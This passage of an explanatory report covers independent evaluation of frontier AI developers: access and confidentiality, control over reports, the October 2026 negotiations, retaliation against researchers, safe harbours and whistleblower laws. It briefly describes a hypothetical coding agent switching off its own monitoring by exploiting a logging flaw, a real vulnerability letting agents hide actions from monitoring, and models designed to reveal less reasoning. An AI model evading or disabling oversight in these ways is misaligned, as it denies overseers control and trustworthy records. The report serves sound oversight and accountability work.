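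Company observers are harder to justify. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion in the October negotiations included having a developer's employees watch embedded teams work. An observer may well stop an evaluator from photographing a screen, but will also stop most employees from saying that their manager ignored a warning. This seems to be why the AI Evaluator Forum letter asks for candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

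The negotiators also discussed a ban on working inside two rival developers at once. Applying the ban to whole organisations would do a lot of damage, because some fields have so few evaluators. It would also rule out comparisons between developers. An evaluator confined to one company could not have written METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A ban that applied only to individuals is much more reasonable, since METR could send different people to each developer. METR agreed to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn, so neither company seems to have insisted on the broader ban.

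Evaluators have their own safeguards. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR warns them against betting on prediction markets about topics they may have inside knowledge of. They should not even confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because someone could then work out by elimination which models it can access.

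METR asks its staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information, and to avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company has a model close to managing some task, except in official communications. As a result, the public hears very little about unreleased models from some of the people who know most about them.

Precautions do not always keep attackers out. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models earlier that year and later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they got no sensitive information. Still, a small nonprofit is an attractive target if it holds the secrets of several frontier developers. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to show that they can handle confidential material before they receive any, and wants developers to provide only the minimum necessary. The first demand is fair, though it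 favours large firms that already have security departments. Whether the second is fair depends on who decides what is necessary.

### What the evaluator has to hide

All these precautions protect the developer from the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the evaluator also needs protection, and that most proposals for secure access overlook this.

They define the problem with sets. Let *P*<sub>D</sub> be everything the developer wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R*<sub>E</sub> everything the evaluator needs from the developer. Let *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>D</sub> be the same things with the roles reversed. There is a privacy problem if either side needs something that the other wants to hide. There is a mutual privacy problem if both do:

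*P*<sub>D</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>D</sub> ≠ ∅.

The evaluator may need the training data, which the developer wants to hide because it was expensive to collect and might expose the company to copyright claims. The evaluator wants to hide its test questions. But the developer needs assurance that the evaluator is not stealing anything or breaking the agreed rules, and the easiest way to get it is to watch what the evaluator does. This lets the developer see the questions, even if it has no interest in them.

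Once that happens, readers can't be sure that the developer hasn't trained on the questions, as with FrontierMath. Some questions are also dangerous themselves, such as those based on classified knowledge of cyberattacks. Even knowing how the evaluator scores a test can spoil it. If an evaluator measures only the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks, a filter that blocks every request will score 100%.

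Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen installed software that used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to recognise the official American emissions test. Outside the test, the software made the pollution controls less effective. Volkswagen could do this because it knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer would not need such sophisticated software, because it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and runs the model on its own machines. It could treat requests from the evaluator's account differently.

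Evaluators usually reach a closed model through the developer's servers, where the developer could record every question. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no data, but an evaluator has no obvious way to check that they do. When the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles for testing AI, tested OpenAI's o3, they withheld their fully private questions because of this risk. They used a "semi-private" set instead and accepted that it might leak.

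Working on company devices or running approved code remotely makes this problem worse, because both improve the developer's security by letting it see more of what the evaluator does. That visibility matters less when the evaluator is reading documents or interviewing staff than when it is running a secret test, so an evaluator could read records on the developer's laptop but keep its best test questions off it.

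The breaches at the three outside companies are a good argument against too much secrecy for evaluators. Anthropic discovered the breaches in its own records, and they might never have been found if evaluators had hidden all their activity from the company. But a developer can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet without reading the test questions, so the two sides should be able to agree on monitoring that is limited to safety.

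Another argument for evaluators sharing their methods with developers is that developers can help improve the tests. After METR, then called ARC Evals, evaluated one of Anthropic's models, the company said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that the developer often knows best how to test its model. They would still rather give evaluators more information about the model than give the developer more information about the test, even if evaluators then waste some time rediscovering what the company already knows.

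Systems that hide the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer are still at an early stage. One demonstration used a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip, but it could run only standard benchmarks, and the evaluator still had to learn the model's architecture. A neutral intermediary could instead see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and the intermediary would become the most attractive target for thieves.

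### Five powers over a report

Once an evaluation is over, the argument moves to the report. People often speak of a developer's "review" of a draft, which can mean any of five powers:

- correcting facts
- redacting secrets
- delaying publication
- approving the text
- forbidding the evaluator to tell readers that anything is missing

In a hypothetical finding, a developer's coding agent switched off its own monitoring in 40 of 50,000 internal tasks over three months by exploiting a flaw in the logging software. Staff noticed the first case within a day, but the company kept using the agent for another seven weeks.

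| Power | What the public reads | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting facts | The agent did this in 31 tasks; in the other nine, staff had switched off the monitoring themselves | The true finding, more accurately than before |
| Redacting secrets | Everything except how the flaw works | How often it happened and how slowly the company reacted, but not how easily another agent could do the same |
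| Delaying publication | The whole finding, a year later | What happened, but too late to avoid the agent while it was in use |
| Approving the text | "Monitoring remained active in over 99.9% of tasks" | That monitoring nearly always worked, with no hint of what the agent did or of the seven weeks |
| Forbidding disclosure of removals | A report with no mention of monitoring | Wrongly, that the evaluator found nothing wrong with it |

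A developer should have the chance to correct factual errors, provided the evaluator decides whether each correction is right. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct errors without influencing the conclusions. It is not always clear where correction ends and influence begins, since a company can also ask for changes of emphasis and tone, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face report.

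Redaction is justified when a passage would help an attacker or a competitor, but almost any number can be a trade secret. In the example, the developer might object to publishing the total of 50,000 tasks because it reveals how heavily the company uses its agent. If the total were redacted, readers would know that the agent had switched off monitoring in 31 tasks, but not whether that was 31 of 50,000 (about 0.06%) or 31 of 500 (about 6%). The evaluators' letter would allow redaction only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and would put a time limit on the process. That list is sensible, but "intellectual property" is broad enough to cover the total number of tasks.

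Delaying publication briefly can make everyone safer if the developer uses the time to fix the flaw before attackers read about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the principles OpenAI published in September 2026 was that the company should have time to fix flaws before findings are published. The contract should name a date after which the evaluator can publish whether or not the fix is ready. Without one, the developer can keep delaying until a newer model has replaced the one in the report and few people still care.

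If a developer must approve every sentence of an evaluator's report, the evaluator will probably write milder sentences, even if the developer never asks for a change. Readers also can't tell whose judgement they are reading.

Forbidding evaluators to disclose removals is the worst of the five, because it makes every other report less believable. Suppose evaluators write 100 reports, 20 of which contain a serious finding. Before publication, developers remove the serious finding from 15 of those 20, and harmless trade secrets from 10 of the other 80. If evaluators can mark the gaps, readers can trust the 70 reports that have neither a gap nor a serious finding, and they know to be suspicious of the 25 with gaps, 60% of which are missing a serious finding. If evaluators can't mark the gaps, 95 reports appear to have no serious finding, and outsiders can't tell which 15 of them (about 16%)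 had one removed.

Soni and Mehraj write that OpenAI received a 61-page report on the test of its monitoring system, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI evidently did not use its rights to suppress all bad news, because the published summary revealed new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

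### The negotiations of October 2026

When Amodei promised to take in embedded evaluators, he said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters cited two people familiar with the private talks, who said that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish.

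One person told Reuters that by 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Reuters did not name its sources, and people involved in a negotiation may have their own reasons for talking to a journalist. A company's opening demand is not its final position. But neither company flatly denied the story.

Anthropic replied that the claim did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, it had made clear that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. Amodei's promise had included no exception for new evaluators. Because the reply described "current" conversations, it also leaves open what Anthropic had asked for on 5 October.

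OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, which does not rule out seeking approval over parts of the text. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Nine days later, METR and Redwood published their summary of the monitoring test, for which they had agreed to different terms.

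Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. METR doesn't get access to customers' data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture.

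Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval; redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first, although Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after its current review. Some caution about new partners makes sense, because an evaluator that has never handled confidential material may publish a secret by mistake, and the developer can't undo that. But a limited right to redact already addresses this risk, so it is hard to see why an evaluator's inexperience should also give the developer approval over its conclusions. Anthropic also decides who moves up a tier, so an evaluator that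 displeases it could lose the chance of more access and publication rights.

The talks ended with terms close to what Amodei had promised, at least for METR. It must have helped that METR is one of the best-known evaluators and doesn't need developers' money. A newer organisation that needed the work would have found it harder to refuse the first tier. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and served as a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

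### Settling a dispute over redaction

Developers and evaluators can disagree about what to redact even when their contract allows redaction only on narrow grounds. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a risk. Someone has to decide whether to redact a passage that falls into both categories.

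A neutral arbiter could read the disputed passage in private and rule on it, as judges sometimes do when a party to a lawsuit claims a document is confidential. The arbiter would need to understand both the secret's commercial value and its bearing on safety, and would have to rule within days for the report to be useful before a release. Few people have this knowledge, and many of them have worked for a developer or an evaluator. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists dispute resolution among the protocols for the evaluators it took on in November. If the developer picks and pays the arbiter, the arbiter has much the same reasons to be lenient as an auditor does.

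Another option is to publish a redacted report and give the full one to somebody with authority over the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest the board and, in some cases, a regulator. The signatories of the letter also want evaluators to have prompt and unfiltered communication with boards. This would help when executives are hiding a problem from the directors, but less when the directors know and would rather keep quiet, since they too benefit if the company does well. A regulator has less reason to keep quiet and may be able to order the company to act. But customers and researchers still see only the redacted version, and have to trust that the board or regulator has read the full one.

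The evaluator can also state publicly what is missing and whether it matters. METR did this for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR the complete text of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages it had removed from the public version. METR assessed what kind of material the removals covered, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were right, whether the company had struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether the missing material was relevant to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

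Anthropic had attributed four of the removals to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. Overall, it considered the removals reasonable and said the missing information had not greatly influenced its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR therefore knows that nothing disastrous was removed. In the earlier example, statements like this would let readers distinguish the 15 gaps that hide something serious from the 10 that don't.

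The statement can be very short. METR's report on the four companies says in one sentence that, except where it notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

A statement about redactions covers only text that was removed, not private information that changed an evaluator's conclusions. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions privately, and METR withdrew or softened several criticisms as a result. For instance, METR wanted more analysis of why the new model refused fewer AI safety research tasks than earlier models, but it dropped the objection after Anthropic told it something about the cause. The public knows that an explanation exists but not what it is. METR marked where private answers had changed its mind, which is more than most evaluators do, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave each answer out of its report.

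Of these options, only a public statement lets people know how far they can rely on a report. It also takes little effort and reveals no secrets if the evaluator words it carefully. Every contract should allow one, and developers that intend to redact only real secrets have little reason to object. An arbiter would then handle only cases where the evaluator says a redaction affects its conclusions and the developer won't give way. Zvi quotes terms under which Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions, so at least two developers now accept the principle with some evaluators.

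A developer that has given up control over a report's text can still keep a secret out of it by never showing the secret to the evaluator. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. An evaluator can't judge how much an unseen document would have mattered, but it can at least list what it asked for and didn't get. METR has said that its report on Anthropic will describe the limits of its access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

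## Protection from retaliation

A developer that has no say over an evaluator's report can still punish the evaluator for writing it. Retaliation means harming people because of what they found, what they disclosed or whom they helped, and the form it takes depends on what they have to lose.

| Target | Means of retaliation |
|---|---|
| Evaluators with an agreement | Shorter tests, a lower tier of access, no renewal, loss of payment |
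| Their individual staff | A ban from the premises, a quiet word to other developers, no job at the developer later |
| Unaffiliated researchers | Account bans, threats to sue over the terms of service |
| Employees who help evaluators | Bad reviews, exclusion from projects, dismissal, loss of shares |
| Nonprofits that criticise the developer | Lawsuits and legal demands for documents |

Protection from retaliation should also cover the AI developer's employees, because evaluators rely on them. An engineer can tell an evaluator which log to open, and without that hint the evaluator may never find it.

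Developers often drop contractors, turn down applicants and dismiss staff for ordinary reasons, so retaliation is easy to disguise and hard to prove. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, but METR's team works on Anthropic's hardware, with models that nobody else can supply.

### Why nobody has to make a threat

Suppose, with invented numbers, that future access to a developer's models is worth 10 to an evaluator. Publishing a critical report unchanged is worth 2 to the evaluator but brings a 30% risk of losing that access. Softening the report is worth 0 and removes that risk.

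| | Risk of losing access | Publish unchanged | Soften |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 30% | 2 + 70% of 10 = 9 | 10 |
| Guaranteed access | 10% | 2 + 90% of 10 = 11 | 10 |

Without a guarantee of access, an evaluator does better by softening its findings. If the developer guarantees access and the risk of losing it falls to 10%, the evaluator does better by publishing the findings unchanged. The two options are equally good when the risk is 20%, which is the value of publishing divided by the value of access.

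This works even if nobody at the developer says anything, because the 30% is the evaluator's own guess, which it may base on what happened to someone else. If a developer drops one evaluator after a harsh report, all the others will raise their guesses, even if the developer had a good reason.

The problem gets worse as access gets deeper. If access is worth 30 instead of 10, publishing is worthwhile only when the risk is below about 7%, and the guarantee in the example is no longer strong enough. An evaluator with a desk inside the company therefore needs a stronger guarantee than one that gets a few days with each new model.

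Softening has risks too. If outsiders have a 25% chance of discovering it, and the evaluator would then lose 8 in reputation, softening is worth only 8 and publishing is the better choice even without a guarantee. This is another reason to have several evaluators look at the same evidence, because each could expose a report that left out the worst of it. An evaluator may also care about honesty far more than these numbers assume.

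### Retaliation or enforcement of confidentiality

Developers must be able to punish people who leak secrets. Evaluators also have rules against leaks, and METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) shows that METR applies its rules even to its policy work and funding. If a METR researcher told a journalist what an unreleased model could do, the developer could fairly end that person's access.

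Several kinds of evidence help to tell enforcement from retaliation:

- **The rule.** Did it exist in writing beforehand, and could an ordinary employee tell what it forbade?
- **The accusation.** Has the company told the accused person what information went to whom, and when?
- **Equal treatment.** Has it punished people who did the same thing but had never criticised it?
- **Timing.** Did the punishment come soon after the criticism, and did the people who decided on it know of the criticism?
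- **Proportion.** Did a minor breach cost someone their job when a warning would have been normal?
- **Review.** Did anyone outside the chain of command examine the evidence?

Equal treatment is probably the most informative of these, but it is easy to misread. People who care about safety are more likely to talk to outside safety researchers, so a leak inquiry conducted in good faith will also mostly affect them. Imagine that 200 employees break a rule about messaging apps, that 20 of them are outspoken about safety, and that the company dismisses three people, all outspoken. If it had picked three of the 200 at random, the chance that all three would be outspoken is less than 1 in 1,000, so the dismissals look like strong evidence of retaliation when compared with the whole group. But if the company was tracing a leak to an outside researcher, and only 12 employees had been in touch with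 him, 10 of them outspoken, then three random picks from those 12 would all be outspoken 55% of the time.

Motives can also be mixed. A manager may discover a real breach by an employee he already wanted to get rid of. It then helps to ask whether the company would have done the same to an employee who had not spoken up.

### Safe harbours for outside researchers

Companies can retaliate against unaffiliated researchers by banning their accounts. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney produced near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him after he published his first results, and banned him again when he opened a new account to continue.

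Southen co-wrote the best-known proposal for preventing this, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). The paper asks developers to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who test a product in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to ban their accounts for that testing. An open letter in March 2024 called for the same promises, and more than 100 researchers had signed it when it was published.

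The technical promise not to suspend researchers' accounts is harder to keep. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot will explain how to build a bomb types the same questions as someone who wants to build one, so a developer can't exempt everyone who claims to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance. Failing that, a developer could give reasons for each suspension and offer an appeal.

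Developers adopted these protections unevenly. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its existing legal promise to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Cohere allowed adversarial testing of its models but made no explicit legal promise. Others promised not to sue over conventional security research, such as finding a way into a customer database, but those promises do not clearly cover getting a chatbot to give dangerous advice. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for this kind of testing, partly because researchers' main difficulty was losing their accounts, which an exemption would not have prevented.

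*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) widened the proposal to a full system for reporting flaws. It would combine safe harbours with a standard report form, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a way to pass a report to every developer whose model has the same flaw. A researcher who files a careful report through an agreed channel is also easier to recognise as acting in good faith.

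The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate legally or technically against the independent evaluators they give access to for monitoring a model after release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta has not. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse customers' data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's disclosure policy.

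Safe harbours do much less for embedded evaluators, who already have permission to test. An evaluator that has signed an agreement with a developer fears not being invited back, and has little reason to fear a lawsuit over the terms of service. A promise not to suspend existing accounts does not oblige the developer to grant access to the next unreleased model. An ordinary safe harbour also would not release an evaluator from a confidentiality agreement it had signed.

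A fixed-term agreement would better protect an embedded evaluator from retaliation, especially if the developer had to give written reasons for ending or not renewing it and the evaluator could publish those reasons. Readers could then judge whether the developer had dropped the evaluator because of an unwelcome finding.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Later that month its security staff questioned several employees, including the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal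 report, says the security staff saw that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt, formerly chief scientist at Redwood Research, had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack.

About a week later, OpenAI called the three researchers to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, and OpenAI replied publicly the next day.

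#### The researchers' account

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), he added that "talking to METR was my job." He had argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access. He believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

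Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking secrets. He had been promoting an agreement among developers not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and removed confidential details before sharing it.

Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed the access for work and had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported this at once.

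All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information.

#### The company's account

OpenAI says its investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter describes. It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman said Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with the access itself in Wang's case.

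OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a normal policy and may also protect it in a lawsuit. But it made a serious accusation in public and withheld the facts needed to check it.

#### What remains unproven

Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether any of the three leaked a secret, or whether their views on safety influenced the decision to dismiss them. The dismissals followed both months of criticism and a real leak, so the timing fits either explanation. Disappearing messages also fit either one. Korbak calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but they also erase the evidence that could have shown whether he leaked anything.

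On the other tests, OpenAI has not made a convincing case in public. It calls its policies clear, yet Korbak's job required him to talk to METR, and the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The researchers also say they never received a written explanation. It may be most useful to find out what happened to the other employees OpenAI questioned. If some of them had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain why it treated them differently.

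Alternatively, OpenAI may have dismissed the wrong people without meaning to punish dissent. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as partly hoping that the episode was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

OpenAI's history makes people suspicious. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024, also over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The blogger Zvi points out that, by Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI at least told him exactly what he had done wrong. Zvi thinks most outsiders who discussed the 2026 dismissals believe the researchers, though he accepts that OpenAI may have had good reasons it can't easily publish.

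#### The effect on colleagues

Korbak says former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell evaluators "what's really going on". These reports come from the people OpenAI dismissed, and nobody has published a survey of those who stayed. But fear would be a natural reaction even if the dismissals were justified, since employees who don't know what the three did can't be sure of avoiding it.

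Even moderate fear of retaliation can greatly reduce an embedded evaluator's chance of learning about a problem from staff. If five employees know about a serious problem and each has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it, the evaluator has an 83% chance of hearing about it. If dismissals frighten staff and reduce each person's chance to 10%, the evaluator's chance falls to 41%. The evaluator also can't tell whether staff are silent because they are afraid or because there is nothing to report.

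The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut ties with METR. OpenAI has not done so, and that autumn METR agreed to work inside OpenAI too. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, which may well be because of its confidentiality rules. But OpenAI was finalising its contracts with outside evaluators at the time, and an evaluator worried about its access would also have kept quiet.

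Clear permission to share information with evaluators would help protect employees from retaliation. Anthropic has told its staff that they should share information with METR except in listed categories. Employees can check that list before a conversation, so it protects them better than a general statement that the company welcomes debate. Reuters reported that METR has also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

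### Non-disparagement terms and the right to warn

OpenAI used to silence former employees more directly. Departing staff who refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024, putting nearly $2 million at risk. After the press reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and would not do so, and it released most former employees from the agreement. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to the shares.

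In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to commit to four principles:

1. not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away earned shares because of such criticism;
2. to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
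3. to support a culture of open criticism, provided staff protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The second principle would have protected employees who took a concern to an outside evaluator, if developers had accepted one as the independent organisation. The fourth is the most contentious, because each employee would decide whether the other channels had failed. A developer could reasonably object that a mistaken employee might then publish a valuable secret without penalty. The signatories replied, in effect, that employees without an adequate channel can only go public. The fourth principle is therefore less necessary if the second works.

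That summer, US senators noted in the *Letter to OpenAI* published by Senator Schatz's office that the company required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether it followed such policies itself.

Giving up the agreements did not end suspicion of retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the dismissal sends a message to everyone who still works there, because almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case.

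### Subpoenas to nonprofits

Developers can also impose legal costs on critics who never had access. In 2025, Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional for-profit company. NBC News reported that October that OpenAI had sent subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it.

Encode had campaigned for California's SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said OpenAI had asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about the restructuring. He later said insurers had declined to cover the group because of the dispute.

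Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that several organisations had begun to oppose the restructuring after Musk sued, and that OpenAI wanted to know who funded them and whether they were coordinating with him. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, so it was fair to ask about its links to him. Encode and the Midas Project denied that he funded them. But OpenAI did not need to request a group's messages with legislators about a safety bill, or a list of the journalists it had spoken to, to find out whether Musk funded it. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI executive, said publicly that the requests didn't seem great.

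Lawyers often ask for more than they need, so the subpoenas don't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. But answering one can take a small organisation weeks, and any former employee whose messages were in those files had a new reason to worry about having talked. A safe harbour like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed would not have helped, because it covers testing a product, not campaigning against its maker.

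### Whistleblower laws

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law. The "right to warn" letter objected that these laws didn't help its signatories, because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Newer AI laws only partly fill this gap.

| Law | Who has protection | Which disclosures qualify | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A developer's employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Not covered |
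| EU Whistleblower Directive, extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and suppliers' staff | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Probably covered for work in the EU |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still a bill | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, and failure to deal with a specific danger to the public | Covered only if they count as the developer's contractors |

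#### California

SB 53 protects a fairly small group. For example, an accountant who discovers that the AI developer she works for has hidden a dangerous incident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Earlier drafts had included contractors and unpaid advisers, which might have covered some evaluators.

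The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The employee must report the concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power over the matter.

A rule that shifts the burden of proof helps when a developer had mixed motives for a dismissal. Once the employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway.

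The October 2026 dismissals show how limited SB 53's protection is. Balesni and Korbak worked on safety, so they might count as covered employees. But a warning that a future design could make models harder to monitor may not describe a specific enough danger, and METR is not among the recipients of disclosures listed in the law. Balesni also discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and those conversations are closer to what SB 53 protects.

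#### The European Union

The EU directive is much broader. It covers job applicants, former staff, the self-employed, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues who help someone report, and organisations connected to that person through work. It bans dismissal, blacklisting and the early cancellation of contracts for services, so it addresses several ways a developer might punish an evaluator.

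To be protected, a whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and must normally report it within the company or to a public authority. Going public is protected only in limited cases, such as when an earlier report led to no action or the danger is imminent. The employer then has to show that any later punishment had another cause.

The directive still covers only reports of breaches of EU law. This restriction matters less because the AI Act obliges the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and failing to do so may itself be a breach. A more serious limit is that most frontier developers and the evaluators embedded in them work in the United States. A researcher in San Francisco would probably struggle to use European employment protections against an American company.

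#### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending in November 2026, after Grassley tried in September to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. The bill would protect people who report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even if the company broke no law. The lack of such protection is the main gap that the "right to warn" signatories complained about.

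It covers independent contractors, which would help some evaluators. A firm that a developer pays for testing might well qualify, but an unpaid nonprofit such as METR might not. Greenblatt's position during the Hugging Face investigation would have been even less clear, because his contract was with METR, not OpenAI.

The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says Democrats will then control both chambers, though the bill has had sponsors from both parties. Another federal proposal could weaken existing protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft under negotiation in September would override state AI laws. If that included SB 53's whistleblower rules and Congress did not replace them, California's safety researchers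 would again have to rely on the general law.

#### Telling an evaluator

These laws mainly protect people who go to their managers or the authorities. An employee who tells an embedded evaluator about a problem may have no protection, even though the company invited the evaluator in to look for problems. California could fix this by adding evaluators to the list of recipients in SB 53. Developers could fix it sooner by promising in their contracts with evaluators not to punish staff for answering questions, and by letting someone outside the company review any dismissal that appears to break that promise.

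Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would clearly oblige a developer to renew its agreement with an evaluator that has criticized it. Even the EU directive lists only the early cancellation of a contract for services as retaliation, not a refusal to renew one. A developer can therefore drop an evaluator when the agreement expires without having to justify the decision in court.

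## Regulatory capture and political pressure

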